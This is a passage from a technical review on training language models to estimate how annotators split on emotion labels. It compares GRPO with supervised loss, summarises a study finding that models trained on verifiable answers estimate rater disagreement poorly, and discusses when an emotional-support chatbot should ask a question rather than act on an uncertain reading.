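Plain GRPO helped only slightly on IEMOCAP and not at all on CREMA-D, even though its reward measured exactly what the developers wanted. This is probably because a reward gives less information than a loss. In supervised training, the KL term indicates how to change the probability of each emotion. In GRPO, the model learns only which of its sampled explanations led to better probabilities. If none of the samples is good, the model has no good example to learn from, which would explain why adding a reference explanation helped so much.

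This isn't a clean test of reinforcement learning against supervised training, because plain GRPO was the only method that never saw GPT-4o's explanations. Still, it suggests that when a developer can read the probabilities directly from the model, a cross-entropy loss on the votes is simpler than a reward and probably works better. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the output is text that the developer can score but not differentiate through, such as the written probabilities in SHALA-LLM or the word lists in AffectGPT-RL.

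The models didn't transfer well to another dataset. After supervised training on CREMA-D, the model had a divergence of 0.38 on IEMOCAP, barely better than the untrained model's 0.40. When it was trained without the explanations, its divergence was 0.52, clearly worse than with no training. On CREMA-D, the explanations hardly mattered (0.21 with them and 0.22 without). A model trained to match one dataset's vote shares may therefore learn the habits of that dataset's actors and raters more than what makes speech ambiguous.

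### Training on verifiable answers

Rewarding a model for exactly matching an emotion label is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Developers mostly use this method for mathematics and code, where one answer is right. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained this way are worse at predicting how annotators disagree.

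They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller related models with chat models built on the same base models but trained on human preferences. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model estimated what share of raters would give a certain answer, such as that a Reddit comment expresses a positive emotion. The data came from GoEmotions, HelpSteer2 and a collection of posts labelled for hate speech.

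On items where raters split most evenly, the estimates from models trained on verifiable answers were closer to the true share in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. The table shows the average error in the estimated share on the evenly split items when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion | Chatbot preferences |
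|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.272 |
| Chat model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.202 |
| Trained on verifiable answers | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 | 0.240 |

Reasoning helped the chat models, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Forcing the other models to reason longer rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the models trained on verifiable answers focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models considered people with different backgrounds.

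None of these models was good at the task. Ni and colleagues chose the evenly split items so that the minority share was between a third and a half. Always answering 50% would therefore give an error of at most 0.167, which is lower than every average in the table. They also fine-tuned two small models on thousands of human labels. On the three emotion tasks, one model's errors ranged from 0.138 to 0.153 and the other's from 0.153 to 0.191. Both did better than the averages in the table, so collecting repeated votes seems to help more than longer reasoning.

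The study provides only indirect evidence about emotion rewards. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from mathematics and code, not emotion labels, and its smaller versions learned by imitating its outputs rather than from rewards. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A direct test would train one model with exact-match emotion rewards and compare the shares it states before and after training.

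Ni and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a distribution from a model. They either asked for the vote share directly or asked for the most likely label ten times and counted the answers. Asking directly was more accurate in 98% of comparisons on the evenly split items. This supports SHALA-LLM's use of written probabilities. It also suggests that developers shouldn't sample a model trained on exact matches and treat the frequencies as vote shares, since its reward favours giving the same answer every time.

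### When a distribution is the wrong output

A model that labels clips for later use should usually report a distribution, but a chatbot that responds to the speaker has to choose one reply. It could pick a reading at random, treating the speaker as angry half the time and sad 30% of the time. This would be worse than always using the most likely reading, just as random choice scores 0.38 in the exact-match example while always choosing the most likely label scores 0.5. The chatbot should therefore act on one reading, even when it would be wrong to predict that emotion with certainty.

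A chatbot can also ask what the speaker is feeling. Suppose a reply that fits the speaker's feelings is worth 1, a reply that misreads them is worth −1, and a short question is worth 0.3. If the speaker is angry with probability q, replying to anger is worth 2q − 1 on average. When q is 50%, that average is 0, so asking is better. When q is above 65%, the chatbot should respond to the anger. The distribution is still useful here as an input to the decision. If an overconfident model put q at 95%, the chatbot would respond to the anger without asking.

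Vote shares are an imperfect input, though, because they estimate what fraction of listeners would hear anger, not how likely the speaker is to be angry. All ten raters could mistake a naturally loud voice for anger. The speaker knows better than any of them, which is another reason to ask the speaker when it matters to get the emotion right.

A spoken reply also needs a tone of voice, and averaging a cheerful tone with a sad one may suit nobody. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) generated ten spoken versions of each reply. They preferred the version whose emotion was closest to that of the person who had replied in the original telephone call, and rejected the one furthest from it. This gives the system a definite tone to learn, but that tone comes from one person on one occasion, and the data don't show whether other listeners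 would have preferred a different one.

For an emotional-support chatbot, it therefore makes sense to train two models separately. One can learn the vote shares, with a loss or a proper scoring rule. The other, which writes the replies, can learn from judgments of whole replies, including replies that ask a question. People should make these judgments where possible, because the language-model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested gave lower scores to replies that asked what the user meant.
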